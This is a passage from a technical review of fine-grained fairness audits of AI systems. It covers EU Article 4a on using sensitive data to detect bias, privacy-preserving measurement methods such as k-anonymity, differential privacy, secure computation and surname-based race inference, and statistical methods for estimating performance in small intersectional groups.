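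The article states that it does not require these additional organisations to look for bias. Providers of high-risk systems will have to, but the same regulation postponed their obligations to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for those that form part of regulated products such as medical devices. Until then, a provider may rely on Article 4a to prepare. Many other systems could go without a fine-grained audit indefinitely, even though the law now permits one.

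Because the company must delete the labels, it may have to collect them again to audit a later version of the model. The article is also unclear about whether an outside auditor hired by the company counts as one of the "other parties" who may not see the data. A cautious auditor could write the code, have the company's authorised staff run it, and receive only group results that have been checked to make sure they don't expose anyone.

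### What "strictly necessary" means for each axis

Article 4a does not define "strictly necessary" or set a maximum number of axes, but an organisation has to explain why it needed the data and why nothing less would have been enough. A reason to record disability does not justify recording religion, so the natural reading is that each axis in the special categories needs its own justification, as does each finer category. Crossing two axes that an organisation already holds also counts as using the data, so already having it is a weak justification.

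Suppose a European city wants to audit a helpline that transcribes calls. Its reasoning might run as follows.

| Axis | Special category data? | Is there a case for using it? |
|---|---|---|
| Age | No | Article 4a not needed, but the ordinary GDPR rules apply |
| Speech impairment | Yes, health data | Strong if synthetic voices do not reproduce real impairments well |
| Ethnic origin | Yes | Weak if the expected problem is accent and the city can measure accent more directly |
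| Religion | Yes | None, unless someone can explain how the software might fail people of one faith |

Accent ratings may indicate ethnic origin, so the third row does not give the city a sure way to avoid the legal restrictions. It does show that the most sensitive label is not always the most informative. An auditor checking whether a hiring tool reacts to applicants' names can change the names on otherwise identical CVs and compare the scores. This test doesn't require anyone's real ethnicity, so it would be hard to argue that collecting ethnicity for the same purpose was strictly necessary.

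Necessity also affects how many people the city can label. In the earlier example, 600 detailed answers were enough to show that transcription errors differed between three Asian groups, so a city with 100,000 callers would struggle to justify recording ethnicity for all of them. But if the city labels too few people to learn anything, it exposes them for no benefit.

Much of this is what a careful auditor would do anyway. A written explanation of why the chosen demographic axes are sufficient can provide most of the record the law requires. The law is less suited to open-ended searches, where the auditor collects many labels in the hope of finding something unexpected. Its text refers to "possible biases", though, which suggests that an auditor need not prove a bias before looking for it. A complaint, a gap in coarse results or a failure in a similar product should help show that the concern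 is real.

### Regulators and disability groups

In January 2026, two EU privacy bodies supported the draft's wider permission in principle (*EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026*, 2026). The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together national privacy regulators, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees the EU's own institutions. They accepted that using sensitive data creates risks for the people in the dataset, but argued that undetected bias may pose a wider risk to everyone whose data the system later processes.

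The EDPB and EDPS were mainly worried about abuse. The Commission's draft had weakened "strictly necessary" to "necessary" for providers of high-risk systems and to "necessary and proportionate" for everyone else, and they wanted "strictly necessary" restored for both groups. They wanted to limit the permission for systems that are not high-risk to cases where the possible harm from bias was serious enough to justify using such data. They also asked for concrete examples and for clarity on whether the new article created a duty to look for bias.

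The final law met most of these requests. It restored the strict necessity standard throughout, included the permit example and ruled out any new duty. It did not adopt the proposed wording of the seriousness test, but it requires a likely effect on safety, rights or discrimination. Privacy regulators also remain responsible for supervising how organisations use the data.

Disability organisations were more critical. The European Disability Forum (EDF), which represents people with disabilities, published *A briefing explaining the AI omnibus deal* in June 2026, shortly before the law's final adoption. The EDF agreed that organisations must find and correct bias against disabled people, but objected to the use of disabled people's health data for this purpose without their consent. It warned that companies and public bodies would largely decide for themselves when they needed the data and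 whether they had stayed within the limits.

This criticism has some force, because the law requires a written justification but no advance approval, so a weak justification may go unnoticed unless a regulator asks to see it. EDF also reports that networks of equality and human rights bodies feared the change would normalise large-scale collection of sensitive data. More than 80 children's rights, family and mental health organisations and experts wanted children's data excluded altogether, but the final article does not exclude it.

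EDF also worries that companies could use bias testing to obtain valuable data for free. A recording of someone with atypical speech can help a company improve its product as well as test it, and Article 4a covers both detecting and correcting bias. EDF wants disabled people to have fair terms and a say in the technology, instead of supplying the data and bearing the risks while others profit.

The disagreement is mainly about whether auditors should need people's consent to use their demographic data. Requiring consent lets everyone control their own label, but the results may leave out those who distrust the organisation most. Using data without consent can make the results more complete, but it exposes some people to a risk they would have refused. An auditor can avoid much of this conflict by recruiting enough willing participants from each group. That is easier for a test of speech software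 than for an audit of past decisions, which has to count the people those decisions were about.

### The position in the United States

US law has no general counterpart to Article 4a, and the rules depend on who holds the data and what they use it for. Gupta and colleagues found in 2023 that the Privacy Act listed no exception for finding bias, although it had one for statistical research. In January 2025, President Trump revoked Biden's order instructing agencies to look for disparities. The federal government is also cutting back the demographic questions it asks.

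The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 tried to prevent discrimination by restricting when lenders could ask applicants about characteristics such as race. Mortgage lenders have to collect this information, but as of 2023 the act still barred lenders from collecting it for many other loans. A bank could therefore use applicants' own answers to check its mortgages for racial disparities, but often could not do the same for its car loans.

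Many other private companies have to set their own limits. *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S* (2024) lists LinkedIn's requirements for measuring racial bias among its US members, which include using as little data as possible, assigning no member a single race and letting members opt out. Andrus and Villeneuve write that the law in many fields forbids asking people for sensitive details but does not forbid using those details to check for discrimination. Organisations in those fields therefore often estimate race from other information, such as names and addresses.

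## Measuring disparities with protected, inferred or missing labels

An auditor can estimate race from names and addresses without asking anyone for a label. When people have already given their labels, an organisation can protect them by making the records less precise, adding noise to the results or computing on encrypted data. Article 4a calls for such protections. All of these techniques can work for large groups, but they fail at different points as the groups get smaller.

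### k-anonymity and Project Lighthouse

A dataset is k-anonymous if every person in it shares their recorded facts with at least k − 1 others. To do this, an organisation replaces exact values with broader ones and deletes rows that still stand out. The invented dataset of 5,000 people in the previous section included ten Korean women over 60, one of whom had a hearing impairment. With k = 5, the ten women can stay as a group, but the auditor must either hide which of them has the impairment or delete her row, because no group can have fewer than k members.

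Airbnb uses k-anonymity in Project Lighthouse, which measures whether hosts accept guests of different perceived races equally often. *Measuring discrepancies in Airbnb guest acceptance rates using anonymized demographic data* (Basu, Berman and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the method with five guests and k = 2.

| Guest | Accepted requests | Rejected requests | After blurring |
|---|---|---|---|
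| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 accepted, 1.5 rejected |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 accepted, 1.5 rejected |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 accepted, 1 rejected |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 accepted, 1 rejected |
| 5 | 11 | 1 | row deleted |

An outside partner then judges each guest's race from a first name and photo. It returns the answer under a random code, which Airbnb can match to the blurred record but not to the guest's account. If guests 1 and 2 are both white, though, anyone who knows guest 1's booking history can still work out guest 1's race. Airbnb therefore changes a label at random wherever a set of matching rows contains only one race.

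To measure how blurring the data affects results, the researchers simulated experiments on 150,000 to 600,000 booking requests, with guests in three groups. Statistical power, the chance of detecting a real change in the acceptance gap, fell by 1–2% with k = 5 and by 5–10% with k = 100. The smallest change that Airbnb could reliably detect rose by up to 20% with k = 5 or 10. Blurring also made changes look smaller. With 400,000 requests, the simulations understated a one-point change by 3.4% on average with k = 5 and by 11.3% with k = 100. Airbnb judged k = 5 acceptable and noted that larger samples could make up for the lost power.

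Random label changes would do far more damage to a rare group. Suppose an audit of 10,000 guests compares a group that makes up 1% of them with everyone else, and the guests fall into 2,000 sets of five matching rows. About 95% of the sets would contain nobody from the group, so the auditor would have to falsely label one guest in each of those sets as a member. The group would then have about 1,900 false members and 100 real ones.

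Before an analysis, Airbnb now checks whether blurring has made the data unreliable. *Measuring Data Quality for Project Lighthouse* (Bloomston, Burke and colleagues, 2025) tested these checks on synthetic versions of the Adult income data. When the blurred data passed, 95.68% of statistical tests agreed with the original data on whether a racial difference was significant and in which direction, compared with 74.29% when it failed. Passing usually takes no more than twice the sample that the analysis would otherwise need, but one real analysis needed 200,000 records, and few fine groups are that large.

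### Differential privacy

Differential privacy adds calibrated random noise to results, so that nobody can tell with confidence whether a particular person is in the data. Formally, take any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one person, and any set S of possible results. A procedure M is differentially private if

P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S).

Smaller values of the parameter ε give stronger protection. At ε = 0.5, one person's presence can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most 1.65.

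The standard method for a count adds noise drawn from a Laplace distribution. The noise has a standard deviation of √2/ε, or about 2.8 at ε = 0.5, and stays within 6 of zero about 95% of the time. If an auditor found 300 errors among 1,000 people, the published error rate would usually fall between 29.4% and 30.6%. With 3 errors among 10 people, it would usually fall between −30% and 90%. *From Statistical Disclosure Control to Fair AI* (2026) identifies this as a basic conflict between privacy and fairness, since fairness metrics need accurate figures for each group and noise distorts small groups' figures most.

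A group is reasonably usable once the privacy noise is smaller than the ordinary chance variation in its results. If the true error rate is p and the group's size is public, this happens when the group has more than

2/(ε² × p × (1 − p))

members. At ε = 0.5 that is about 40 people for an error rate of 30%, and about 90 for an error rate of 10%.

Each further release about the same people weakens their privacy protection. A clinic that wanted to keep the total ε at 0.5 over four quarterly reports would have to set it at 0.125 for each, which would give the noise a standard deviation of 11. That much noise would protect against someone subtracting one report from the next, but it would also obscure the results for most fine groups.

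*Access Denied* (2025) tested how much noise an outside auditor can tolerate in tables of a model's correct and incorrect predictions. With 1,000 people the results became reliable at an ε of about 0.5, and with more than 5,000 people an ε of 0.05 was enough. These sizes are for the whole sample, so they offer little assurance that results for a group of 30 people within it would be reliable.

An organisation can also add noise to each person's label before anyone counts anything. LinkedIn does this with the race its members volunteer in a survey, as Osoba, He and colleagues (2026), in *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints*, describe. With six categories and ε = 4.5, its software keeps the true label with probability

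e^4.5/(e^4.5 + 5) = 94.7%

and otherwise switches it to one of the other five at random. Even this light noise can swamp a small group. If 100 of 10,000 respondents are Native American, about 95 of them keep the label, but about 104 other people receive it. An auditor who knows the switching rate can correct for this on average, though the corrected figure is less precise. Finer categories make the problem worse. With 26 categories, as in the Boston hospital study, the same ε would switch 22% of labels instead of 5%.

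### Computing on split or encrypted data

Secure computation lets several parties calculate a total without any of them seeing the individual records. One version is called secret sharing. For example, a survey firm could record each person's answer as 1 if they belong to the group and 0 if they don't. It would then split each answer into random-looking numbers that add up to that answer, and send each number to a different institution.

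| | Institution A | Institution B | Institution C | Real answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 52 | 71 | −122 | 1 |
| Person 2 | −18 | 40 | −22 | 0 |
| Person 3 | 9 | −63 | 55 | 1 |
| Total | 43 | 48 | −89 | 2 |

Each institution adds up its own column and reveals only the total. The three totals sum to 2, the number of group members, but no institution can tell who those members are.

Meta, which owns Instagram, announced a system of this kind in *Assessing fairness of our products while protecting people's privacy* (2022). Instagram users could tell an outside survey firm their race, and the firm split the answers among institutions including Northeastern University, Texas Southern University and the University of Central Florida. Meta knew who had responded but not what they had said. It sent the institutions encrypted model results under random identifiers, and they returned a total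 for each group, with noise added.

In LinkedIn's system, one team inside the company holds estimates of members' race and another holds the model's results. Each team encrypts its member IDs so that the two can match records without reading them. The team with the race estimates uses encryption that allows addition to compute weighted totals of results it cannot see. The other team decrypts only the totals. When Osoba and colleagues tested the process on synthetic data with known answers, its results were correct to within 0.0003.

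Encryption protects the inputs but not the output, so subtracting one exact total from another can still expose someone, as in the clinic example. Meta's design adds noise to the totals for this reason. LinkedIn sets minimum group sizes and prohibits some measurements.

Encryption sets no minimum group size, but LinkedIn still used coarse groups in one of its two published audits. The test compared members ranked next to each other, and six racial groups make 15 pairings, each of which needs enough data. To gain statistical power, the company combined Black, Hispanic and Native American members into one group and everyone else into another. It found little bias, but merging could hide errors in opposite directions for Black and Hispanic members.

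The other audit kept all six groups and found no statistically significant difference in recommendation quality. Neither team could inspect individual cases to explain its results. Testing the software cost at least ten times as much as testing a comparable system run by one party.

### Inferring race from a surname and address

LinkedIn has self-reported race for only about 6% of its US members. It tried to adjust for the difference between these volunteers and everyone else, which gave the right direction of bias but not a reliable size. It therefore relies mainly on Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), the standard US method for estimating race from a surname and address. The probability that someone with surname s who lives in area g belongs to race r is

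P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) / (the sum of the same product over all races).

Take an invented surname and area, with only three races to keep the sum short.

| | Asian | Black | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of people with the surname, P(r given s) | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| Number per million of that race who live in the area, P(g given r) | 100 | 10 | 20 |
| Product | 40 | 2 | 8 |
| Probability (product divided by 50) | 80% | 4% | 16% |

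The surname alone gives a 40% chance that the person is Asian, and the address raises it to 80%. The formula assumes that surname and address are unrelated among people of the same race, which is only roughly true.

### How proxy labels distort a gap

Suppose a neighbourhood has 100 people with surname X, 80 of them Korean, and 100 people with surname Y, 20 of them Korean. A model makes errors on 20% of Koreans and 10% of everyone else, whatever their surname, so it makes 18 errors among the people named X and 12 among those named Y. An auditor who doesn't know who is Korean can estimate the gap in error rates between Koreans and everyone else in three ways.

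| Method | Koreans | Others | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True error rates | 20% | 10% | 10 points |
| Give everyone their most likely label | 18% | 12% | 6 points |
| Count each person in both groups, weighted by probability | 16.8% | 13.2% | 3.6 points |
| Solve for the rates that would produce 18 and 12 errors | 20% | 10% | 10 points |

Giving everyone their most likely label puts some people in the wrong group. Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai (2026), in *ℓBISG*, show that the estimated gap within an area equals the true gap multiplied by 1 − a − b, where a is the share of people labelled Korean who are not Korean and b is the share of people labelled non-Korean who are Korean. Both are 20% in the example, so the estimated gap is 60% of the true gap. Guidehouse, the outside reviewer, reports that Meta uses a 50% probability threshold in the ad delivery audits it carries out under a legal settlement.

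Weighting by probability estimates group sizes better than assigning each person the most likely label. In Florida's voter file, assigning the most likely race overstated the white share by 5.8 points, while averaging the probabilities understated it by 1.4. But weighting can shrink a measured gap even more than assigning labels does, as the example shows. LinkedIn's audits use weighting, and Osoba and colleagues acknowledge that people with uncertain labels pull measured gaps towards zero. A finding of "no significant difference" is therefore weaker evidence than it would be with self-reported labels.

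The last method in the table solves two equations, 0.8x + 0.2y = 18 and 0.2x + 0.8y = 12. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (McCartan, Fisher and Goldin, 2023) introduces BIRDiE, a correction method that applies the same idea statistically across many surnames and places. In a test on North Carolina voters, BIRDiE reduced the error in estimated racial differences in party registration by up to 84%. It assumes that surname is unrelated to the outcome among people with the same race, address and other recorded characteristics. A hiring tool that reacts to applicants' names would violate this assumption, because it might treat a Korean applicant named Smith differently from one named Kim.

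Proxies can exaggerate a gap as well as shrink it. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) notes that some mortgage studies found overestimates and others underestimates, and suggests that differences between places explain the overestimates. BISG's predictions for Black people are most certain for those who live in mostly Black areas. If lenders treat everyone in those areas worse, the estimate for Black borrowers will give too much weight to the people with the worst outcomes.

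When an auditor cannot correct the error, a sensitivity analysis can show how much it might matter. In *De-Biasing the Bias*, Wastvedt, Snoke and colleagues (2024) derive its effect on measures such as the false negative rate. The effect depends on how wrong the probabilities of group membership are among the patients a model misses and among those it finds. Suppose a model misses 300 of 1,000 patients who have a disease, and the proxy labels give one group a false negative rate of 40%. If the group's average probability is off by up to 2 percentage points among the missed patients and correct among the rest, the group's true false negative rate could be above or below 40%.

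| Group's true share of patients with the disease | Possible range for its false negative rate |
|---|---|
| 10% | 36% to 44% |
| 1% | 4% to 76% |

The proxy gives the auditor almost no information about the smaller group. A larger dataset would not narrow the range, because the range comes from wrong labels rather than chance. Greengard and Gelman (2023), in *An improved BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation*, also found that BISG has poor relative accuracy for small groups. They improve the method by adjusting its estimates to match known totals, such as the racial make-up of a state's voters.

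### Proxy labels for crossed and finer groups

Analyzing race and sex together adds an error when race is inferred from surnames, because many women take their husband's surname and the proxy may then assign them his race. In *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation*, Dasanaike (2026) used voter files from six southern US states to test a version of BISG that also includes first names.

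| Classified correctly | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Asian | 55.2% | 64.8% |
| Hispanic | 79.0% | 85.8% |
| Black | 77.8% | 76.0% |
| White | 90.6% | 91.9% |

North Carolina's files also record earlier surnames, so he could classify the same women by either name. Among Asian women who had changed their surname and shared it with a partner of another race, the method correctly classified 13.5% using the current surname and 40.1% using the earlier one.

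About 13% of the Asian women in the six states share a surname with a partner of another race. If they differ from other Asian women in the outcome, leaving them out biases the estimate. Dasanaike gives the bias of a probability-weighted estimate as

m(1 − m)(a₀ − a₁)/(m × a₁ + (1 − m) × a₀) × d.

Here m is these women's share of the group, a₁ is the average probability the method assigns to their correct race, a₀ is the same average for the other women, and d is the difference between the two sets of women's outcomes. With m = 13%, a₁ = 15%, a₀ = 70% and d = 10 points, the bias is about 1 point. The formula leaves out women of other races whom the method wrongly counts as Asian.

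BIRDiE can do worse, because surnames taken at marriage violate its central assumption. It nearly doubled the gap in party preference between Asian women and Asian men. Using maiden names, or ignoring the surnames of women who share one with their partner, removed much of the bias. But auditors rarely have maiden names. Even in North Carolina, where many married women use their maiden name as a middle name, Dasanaike's rule recovered only 20% of the earlier surnames.

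Inferring finer groups within a category is harder still, because the US Census Bureau publishes the racial make-up of surnames only for names that appear at least 100 times, and only for a few broad categories. BISG has no table from which to estimate that someone is Korean or Hmong. One older solution is a list of distinctive surnames. *Surname lists to identify South Asian and Chinese ethnicity from secondary data* tested two lists on a health survey in Ontario, Canada. About 90% of the people each list picked out belonged to the group, but the lists found only 899 of 1,129 Chinese respondents and 654 of 1,400 South Asian respondents. An audit based on the South Asian list would miss more than half the group, and the people it missed might get different results from those it found.

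Some surnames can't distinguish between Asian groups because they are common in several of them. *Operationalizing racialized exposures in historical research on anti-Asian racism and health* lists six, including Lee, Lim and Tan. Many Filipino surnames are also common among Latinos because Spain colonised the Philippines and much of Latin America.

Chasalow and colleagues use such lists only as a starting point. Their software learns what the names on each list have in common, so it can also score names that aren't on any list. It then compares the places where similar names are common with the places where each group lives, to calculate what share of each group has those names. This matters for a name like Lee, which was on their list of Asian surnames even though most Florida voters with that surname are white or Black.

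The researchers tested the method on present-day US voters, on Lebanese religious sects and on the 1900 US census, which counted Chinese and Japanese people separately. Its accuracy was comparable to BISG's where both methods could run. This is promising for finer groups, but Chinese and Japanese surnames in 1900 are probably easier to tell apart than those of today's Korean and Chinese Americans, who share more names and often marry people from other groups. The method also requires data on where each group lives or, without that, much better name lists.

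### Choosing between the techniques

| Technique | Who holds the labels | What can leak | Smallest usable group |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-anonymity | The auditor, attached to blurred records | A label shared by everyone with matching rows | k people, or far more if the auditor also changes labels at random |
| Differential privacy (ε = 0.5, one release) | Whoever adds the noise | A limited amount, which grows with each release | About 40 people at a 30% error rate, 90 at 10% |
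| Secure computation | Several parties, in split or encrypted form | Exact totals, unless someone adds noise | Depends on the noise or the minimum size, not the encryption |
| BISG | Anyone with names, addresses and census tables | A guess about each person's race, which may be wrong | Usually a broad census category, however many people are in the data |

For Korean women over 60, an auditor would do best to recruit volunteers who report their own ethnicity, then split or encrypt their answers and add noise to the totals. That would take at least several dozen women, and more if the auditor wanted to publish results for smaller subgroups. BISG is better suited to a first check of broad categories when nobody has asked for labels. A gap in that check may justify collecting self-reported labels, but finer groups could still have a gap even if the check shows none.

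## Estimating performance when groups are small

Even with accurate labels, a narrowly defined group may be too small for a reliable performance estimate. Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024), in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, drew a test set of 5,000 patients from US hospital records of people with diabetes. Of the 2,689 women in the set, 620 are over 80, and six of those are Hispanic. Crossing sex, race and age gives 32 groups, of which eight have fewer than ten people and nearly half have fewer than 25.

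The model under test predicts which patients will return to hospital within 30 days, so that staff can offer them extra care. The auditor has six cases from which to judge whether the model works badly for Hispanic women over 80.

### How noisy a small group's result is

Suppose a model is right about a share p of everyone in a group, and the auditor tests n of them chosen at random. The measured accuracy will typically miss p by about

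√(p(1 − p)/n),

which is the standard error. About 95% of such measurements fall within 1.96 standard errors of the truth. For a true accuracy of 80%, the formula gives these figures.

| Group | People | Standard error | 95% of results fall within |
|---|---|---|---|
| All women | 2,689 | 0.8 points | ±1.5 points |
| Women over 80 | 620 | 1.6 points | ±3.1 points |
| A group of 100 | 100 | 4.0 points | ±7.8 points |
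| A group of 25 | 25 | 8.0 points | ±15.7 points |
| Hispanic women over 80 | 6 | 16.3 points | roughly ±32 points |

Halving the standard error takes four times as many people. The sample size n includes only the people the base metric covers. If one in ten of the 620 women over 80 returned to hospital, their false negative rate would be calculated from only 62 people. If the true value of that rate were 20%, the standard error of the estimate would be about 5 percentage points.

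The formula is unreliable in the smallest groups because the auditor doesn't know p and has to use the measured share instead. If the model is right about all six Hispanic women over 80, the formula gives a standard error of zero, even though six people are too few to show that the model is always right. Wilson's interval avoids this problem and runs from 61% to 100%. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) confirms in simulations that the usual intervals contain the true value too rarely in very small groups. For the same reason, *meval* (2025), a software toolbox for comparing groups, uses a different method to calculate AUC intervals in groups of 50 or fewer.

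### Gaps that come from chance alone

Suppose a model is right about 80% of people in every one of 32 groups, and the auditor tests 100 people in each. Some groups will score above 80% by luck and others below. The highest and lowest of 32 such scores are on average 4.1 standard errors apart, so the auditor should expect a gap of 16 to 17 points even though the model is equally accurate for every group.

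| People in each group | Expected gap, 2 groups | Expected gap, 8 groups | Expected gap, 32 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 9 points | 23 points | 33 points |
| 100 | 5 points | 11 points | 17 points |
| 400 | 2 points | 6 points | 8 points |
| 1,600 | 1 point | 3 points | 4 points |

An auditor who allowed gaps of up to 10 points would fail this model almost every time, even though it performs equally well for every group. Lum and colleagues split 5,000 simulated people into between 5 and 150 groups, and all six summary scores they examined overstated the true disparity. They point out that a developer may sacrifice accuracy for everyone to fix a gap that is mostly noise. They also note that if people are spread evenly over the categories, a model will look less fair across 40 languages than across 15 age bands even when the true differences are equally large.

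Their correction uses the variance of the group results, which is roughly the average squared distance from the mean. On average,

observed variance = true variance + average squared standard error,

so the auditor can estimate the true variance by subtracting the last term. With 100 people per group and an accuracy of 80%, noise contributes 4² = 16. If the group results have a standard deviation of 6 points, the observed variance is 36 and the corrected variance is 20, which means that the true accuracies have a standard deviation of about 4.5 points. If the subtraction gives a negative number, Lum and colleagues use zero.

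The corrected figure needs its own margin of error. The usual way to get one is bootstrapping, in which the auditor draws many new samples from the test set, allowing repeats, and sees how much the figure varies. But each new sample adds a second round of noise to the noise already in the data. Lum and colleagues therefore subtract nearly twice as much from each resampled variance. For a group of n people with resampled accuracy y, the amount is

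2y(1 − y)/n − y(1 − y)/n²,

averaged over all the groups. They simulated 100 groups of 50 people and counted how often a 95% interval contained the true variance.

| True accuracies | No correction | Single correction | Double correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% in every group | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
| Spread from 10% to 90% | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |

The double correction changed the conclusion for a model that predicts income from the Adult data. The model's true positive rate seemed almost certain to vary by both race and age before the correction, but the corrected intervals included zero. The noise came from groups such as people over 85, who made up 0.1% of the test set. The true positive rates may still differ, but the data are insufficient to establish a difference. The corrected variance also describes all the groups together, so it does not identify which group has a problem.

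### Testing many groups at once

To find that group, an auditor can test each group against everyone else. At the usual 5% level, 32 independent tests of a model that performs equally well for every group have an 81% chance of producing at least one false alarm. The Bonferroni correction, which the Boston hospital study used, divides the 5% by the number of tests. Himmelreich and colleagues note that this keeps the chance of any false alarm at 5% or less.

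The correction makes real gaps harder to detect. In a group of 100 with an expected accuracy of 80%, a shortfall must exceed 12.7 points to count as significant if the auditor tests 32 groups, compared with 7.8 points if they test only that one. Testing only the five groups where someone had reason to expect harm would lower the threshold to 10.3 points, provided the auditor chose them before seeing the results. An auditor who wants leads to follow up and can accept some false ones could use the less strict Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged groups.

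Audits of small groups miss many real gaps even without a correction. If a model is right for 80% of one group and 75% of another, an auditor needs about 1,100 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a drop to 70% takes about 290 people in each group, and a drop to 60% about 80. Few datasets have groups that large once they are finely divided. *KAISEN* (2026), a benchmark for clinical risk models, sorts its test patients into 78 groups with a median size of 308. The smallest group, uninsured Black patients, has 30.

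### Why dropping or merging small groups defeats the purpose

Many auditors deal with the noise by setting a minimum group size. For example, *Same Model, Different People* (2026) reports selection rates only for groups with at least 100 records, and error rates only if a group also has 30 positive and 30 negative cases. Even a minimum of 25 people would remove nearly half of the diabetes groups, including Hispanic women over 80. Fine-grained audits are meant to check groups like these, and Lum and colleagues warn that excluding them may marginalise their members further. A minimum size also lets an organisation avoid scrutiny by testing few people from a group.

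Merging small groups into "Other" keeps their members in the totals but brings back the averaging that a fine-grained audit is meant to avoid. People in "Other" may share nothing except belonging to a small group, so even a bad result would be hard to explain.

If an auditor has to merge small groups, it is better to combine those that have something relevant in common, such as Hispanic women over 80 and Hispanic women aged 60 to 79.

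### How structured regression borrows from related groups

Herlihy and colleagues keep every group and use the results of related groups to stabilize the estimate for a small one. Data from six Hispanic women over 80 provide little information on their own, but the test set also contains 614 other women over 80, as well as younger Hispanic patients.

The method begins by treating each group's measured result Z as its true value μ plus random error:

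Z = μ + error.

The error for a group of n people has variance σ²/n, so it tends to be larger in smaller groups. Herlihy and colleagues estimate a single σ² from all the groups together, because a group of, say, six people is too small to show how much results vary.

The next step is to describe each group by its attributes. For Hispanic women over 80, leaving medical history aside, the regression estimates

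μ = baseline + Hispanic + female + over 80 + own term,

where every item on the right is a number to be found. Many patients contribute to the terms for race, sex and age. The own term belongs to this group alone, and lets it differ from what its race, sex and age would predict. The 32 groups need 42 terms in all: four for race, four for age, two for sex and 32 own terms. The researchers added seven more for medical history and outcomes, such as the average number of diagnoses in each group.

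A regression with more terms than groups could reproduce every noisy result exactly. To prevent this, Herlihy and colleagues use lasso, a method that penalises large terms. It minimises

(the sum over groups of (n/σ²) × (estimate − Z)²) + λ × (the sum of the absolute values of all terms except the baseline).

Large groups get more weight because their results are less noisy. When λ is zero, the estimates equal the raw results. When λ is very large, every term except the baseline disappears and every group gets the same estimate. The researchers choose a value in between by cross-validation, repeatedly fitting the regression to nine tenths of the data and checking it on the remaining tenth.

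The penalty biases the estimates, so ordinary confidence intervals around them are too narrow. Herlihy and colleagues therefore use lasso to pick out the terms that matter, then fit a second regression that penalises only the others. They bootstrap the errors of this two-stage fit to get the intervals. In their tests, these intervals contained the true value about as often as they should and were up to 20% narrower than the standard ones.

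### Testing what drives the differences

The same framework can test which attributes matter. A goodness-of-fit test checks whether adding terms to a regression improves the fit by more than chance would. The researchers leave out the groups' own terms for these tests, because those terms would fit every result perfectly.

In the diabetes data, race, sex and age improved the fit for selection rate, false positive rate and accuracy even after the regression accounted for medical history, so medical history alone did not explain the differences. The test showed no such improvement for the false negative rate, but Herlihy and colleagues warn that the intervals are too wide for this to count as evidence of equal performance.

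They also examined five commercial speech recognisers, using 4,282 audio clips from 105 speakers. When they treated each clip as a separate case, the combination of race and sex seemed to matter beyond their separate effects. But clips from the same speaker tend to be alike. After they averaged each speaker's clips, the separate effects of race and sex were enough to explain the results. An auditor who counts recordings or hospital visits instead of people can easily find an interaction that the data do not support.

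The tests can give false positives for other reasons. The researchers created four artificial datasets in which they controlled what caused the differences. In one, the results depended only on the number of diagnoses, but the test still showed a highly significant interaction between age and race.

### How the methods compare

To measure accuracy, Herlihy and colleagues treated 73,988 hospital admissions as the whole population, which gave them a true value for every group. They then drew 20 test sets of 5,000 admissions and, on six base metrics, compared structured regression with four other methods, including the standard one of measuring each group separately.

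The James-Stein estimator (1961) moves every group's result towards the overall average by the same fraction of its distance from that average. The fraction is large when the results vary no more than they would from noise alone, and gets smaller as they vary more.

Empirical Bayes moves small groups further than large ones. If the true accuracies have a standard deviation of 5 points, the weight on a group's own result is

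0.05²/(0.05² + σ²/n),

and the rest of the weight goes to the average. With σ² = 0.16, a group of six gets a weight of 9%, a group of 100 gets 61%, and a group of 620 gets 91%.

The remaining method was model-based metrics, which Miller and colleagues introduced in 2021. It fits a statistical model to the distribution of the AI system's scores, then calculates the base metric from that model. It does not work directly for systems that produce no scores, such as speech recognisers judged by word errors.

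Structured regression, James-Stein and empirical Bayes were all much more accurate than the standard method and model-based metrics, especially in groups of 25 or fewer. Structured regression tended to do best in small groups, and empirical Bayes was marginally better in large ones. Model-based metrics gave the narrowest intervals, but those intervals excluded the true value too often. The three leading methods were similar enough in accuracy that the choice between them can be based on convenience. Structured regression has the advantage of established procedures for intervals and tests.

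*SureMap* (Khodak, Mackey and colleagues, 2024), a later method from an overlapping team, also combines an overall effect, effects for single attributes and effects for combinations, but tunes the amount of smoothing without cross-validation. It was significantly more accurate than structured regression on the diabetes and Adult data, and about as accurate as James-Stein on speech data.

SureMap can also use results from other organisations that have bought the same model. These organisations need to share only their group averages and group sizes. When Khodak and colleagues tested one income model separately in 50 US states and territories, pooling the results typically gave half the error of the standard method. A small city auditing its helpline could benefit similarly from other cities' audits. But the researchers measured accuracy only for groups with at least 40 people in the full data,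 so the gains for the rarest groups remain uncertain.

### What borrowing can hide

These methods are more accurate on average, but they can be badly wrong about a group whose problem is unique to it. In structured regression, a group's own term has to overcome the penalty. If the other terms stay fixed, the regression ignores any departure from the prediction smaller than

λσ²/(2n),

and shrinks larger departures by the same amount. Take σ² = 0.16 and an invented λ of 30. The limit is 2.4 points for a group of 100 but 40 points for a group of six. Suppose the model is right about only three of the six Hispanic women over 80, while their race, sex and age predict an accuracy of 78%. The shortfall of 28 points disappears, and the auditor reports 78%.

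That could be a reasonable guess, because if the true accuracy were 78%, there would still be about a 12% chance of the model getting three or fewer of the six right. But the auditor would report the same figure if the true accuracy were 50%.

Fairness gerrymandering is especially easy to miss in this way, because no problem appears when each attribute is considered alone, which pulls the estimate for the intersectional group towards the average. In the audit of IBM's face analysis product, the error rate for darker-skinned women was about 16 percentage points higher than the separate effects of skin type and sex predicted. The penalty above would shrink a departure of that size to zero in a group of 15 or fewer.

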